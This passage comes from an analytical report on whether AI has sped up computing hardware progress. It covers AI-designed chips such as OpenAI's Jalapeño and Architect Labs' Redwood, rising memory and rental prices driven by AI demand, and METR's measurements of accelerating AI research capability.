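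The feedback from Jalapeño to AI research will also be limited at first. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not design the chip for training new models, so it still depends heavily on Nvidia. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* likewise predicts that OpenAI will keep using Nvidia's hardware for training, and describes Jalapeño's software as immature. OpenAI is using AI to improve that software. For selected parts of one model, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. As with AlphaEvolve's kernels, this makes better use of a chip without making it cheaper.

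### Architect Labs' Redwood

Redwood, a small AI chip for robots and drones from the start-up Architect Labs, is a more ambitious test of AI design but is further from production. Two people wrote the specification. The company's AI system then produced the logic, the tests and the chip's basic software in less than two weeks, according to 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, which includes a translation of the company's paper. When the specification changed, the system could usually produce and test a new version within 48 hours. A language model running on Redwood also helped to find improvements for the next version.

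Redwood exists only as a design running on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate other designs. Architect Labs projects from measurements on the FPGA that a version made on Samsung's 8-nanometre process would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small robotics computer whose chip is made on a similar process. A finished chip could fall short of the projection or have faults that the tests missed.

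The same paper cites figures showing that only 14% of chip projects work correctly the first time a factory makes them, the lowest share in almost two decades, and that 75% run late. Architect Labs concludes that AI has sped up individual tasks without clearly speeding up whole projects. Chips have also become more complex, so projects might have run even later without AI.

The table shows how long energy efficiency, growing by 40% a year, would take to match each of the main gains. AlphaEvolve's gain is in software, so only its size is comparable.

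| Case | Gain | Time for the same gain at the usual pace | Who measured it | In a manufactured chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, layout of Trillium | At most 7% | At most 10 weeks | Google | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, job scheduling | 0.7% | 1 week | Google | Software only |
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini training | 1% | 11 days | Google | Software only |
| Jalapeño, whole chip | 1.5- to 1.9-fold | 14 to 23 months | OpenAI and SemiAnalysis | Yes |
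| Redwood, whole chip | 3.4-fold (projected) | 3.6 years | Architect Labs | No |

The gains we can attribute to AI alone amount to weeks of ordinary progress. The two large gains are for entire chips and may come mostly from specialisation, since Jalapeño does only inference and Redwood targets small models on low-power devices.

### How demand for AI makes computing dearer

AI has had a more visible effect on hardware prices, often raising them. Demand for chips can jump within months, but new factories take years to build, so buyers compete for a nearly fixed supply in the meantime.

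Memory is the clearest example. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, according to the memory maker Micron. When manufacturers switch to it, they make less memory for everything else. Reuters reported in November 2025 that a 32-gigabyte memory module from Samsung cost $239, up from $149 in September. The research firm TrendForce then forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026.

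The price of renting computing power fell and then rose. In June 2025 Amazon cut the price of renting some Nvidia chips by up to 45%. In January 2026 it raised the price of reserving a machine with eight H200 chips by 15%, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, so a customer who kept using the same machine got 13% less computing per dollar.

Strong demand lets Nvidia charge much more for AI chips than they cost to make. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, its gross margin was about 73%, so goods that sold for $100 cost about $27 to produce. If competition reduced the margin to 50%, the price would fall to $54 and a dollar would buy 1.85 times as much computing. The hardware trend, growing at 49% a year, takes 18 months to produce the same improvement.

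Rising costs can offset hardware progress. If memory makes up a fifth of the price of an AI server and doubles in price, the server costs 20% more, which cancels five to six months of progress at the same rate. A real improvement in chip design could therefore fail to raise operations per dollar that year.

Over a longer period, high prices pay for more research and more factories. Nvidia's research spending rose from $7.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, and TSMC has also raised its investment plans. How much the extra research speeds up hardware depends on the parallelization penalty. With *GATE*'s default value of 0.14, doubling the industry's research spending would initially raise hardware growth from 27.5% to about 30% a year. With no penalty, growth would initially rise to 55%.

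Demand for AI could therefore hold operations per dollar below the old trend for several years and then push it above that trend. If prices dropped sharply around 2030 because many new factories had opened, a forecaster who looked only at prices might wrongly attribute the drop to a chip breakthrough by AI researchers.

### Faster progress in AI models

AI has taken over far more of the work at AI companies than in chip factories. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But AI completed just 26% of research and development with only high-level supervision in August, so it does less of the research than its share of code suggests. OpenAI and Google also report using AI in nearly all their technical work, though OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers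 could finish in hours or days.

METR estimated speed directly, which these shares don't, and found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. But METR studied model development, which can speed up long before chip factories do.

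METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, shows a similar acceleration across the industry. The first three rates in the table come from ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the last comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

| Period | Doubling time of the time horizon | Growth per year |
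|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's update of November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10-fold |

A forecaster who treated the long-run doubling time as constant would have expected the horizon to grow about 3.3-fold a year, but it grew roughly three times as much. The exact rate is uncertain because METR had begun to run out of tasks that were hard enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, so the latest rate comes from a slightly different test than the earlier ones.

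The trend also describes work with checkable answers better than work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Chip research includes both kinds of work, since a computer can check whether a circuit gives the right answers, but choosing which new transistor to spend five years developing takes judgment.

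More spending could explain part of the acceleration. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon grows in step with computing power. Investment by the five largest American cloud companies grew by about 42% a year between 2020 and 2026, but it is on course to double in 2026. If computing power per dollar grows by 49% a year throughout, purchases of computing power grow 2.1-fold in a year when spending rises by 42% and 3-fold in a year when it doubles. In the model, this change would shorten the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to 4.8 months, with no change in the hardware trend and no help from AI researchers.

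That calculation is crude, because investment includes land and buildings, and companies take time to put new chips to use. Spending also can't be the whole explanation if METR was right to attribute most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI. AI labour and spending have probably both shortened the doubling time, but both could do so without chips improving faster.

### Whether the hardware trend has bent

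So far, no measurement shows that AI labour has changed the hardware trend. The best candidate for such an effect is the recent rise in annual growth of performance per dollar from 32% to 49%, but that happened mostly because buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, when the best language models could complete only software tasks that take people a few minutes. Older AI tools may have helped with parts of the design, but AI systems that can do a day's engineering work came too late to contribute.

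The time between generations hasn't clearly shortened either. Nvidia introduced new data-centre chip designs in 2020, 2022 and 2024, and scheduled the next, Rubin, for 2026. It now releases improved versions in the years between, but it announced that faster schedule before AI agents could do much engineering. TSMC's manufacturing schedule shows no sign of a shorter cycle, with about three years planned between its 2-nanometre process and A14.

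A modest effect from AI would be hard to see. If AI raised growth in operations per dollar from 49% to 60% a year, a dollar would buy only 7% more computing than on the old trend after one year and 24% more after three. Changes in memory prices or Nvidia's margin could easily hide that difference, and 60% is still within Epoch AI's 90% interval for the present rate.

The data also lag behind AI progress. Chips designed with the AI of late 2026 will reach data centres in 2027 at the earliest, and manufacturing processes that AI helps to invent will take several years longer. The record so far therefore mostly measures what people achieved with weaker tools. It rules out a large acceleration before 2026, but it is weak evidence of how strongly hardware will respond to the AI systems that chip designers have just begun to use.
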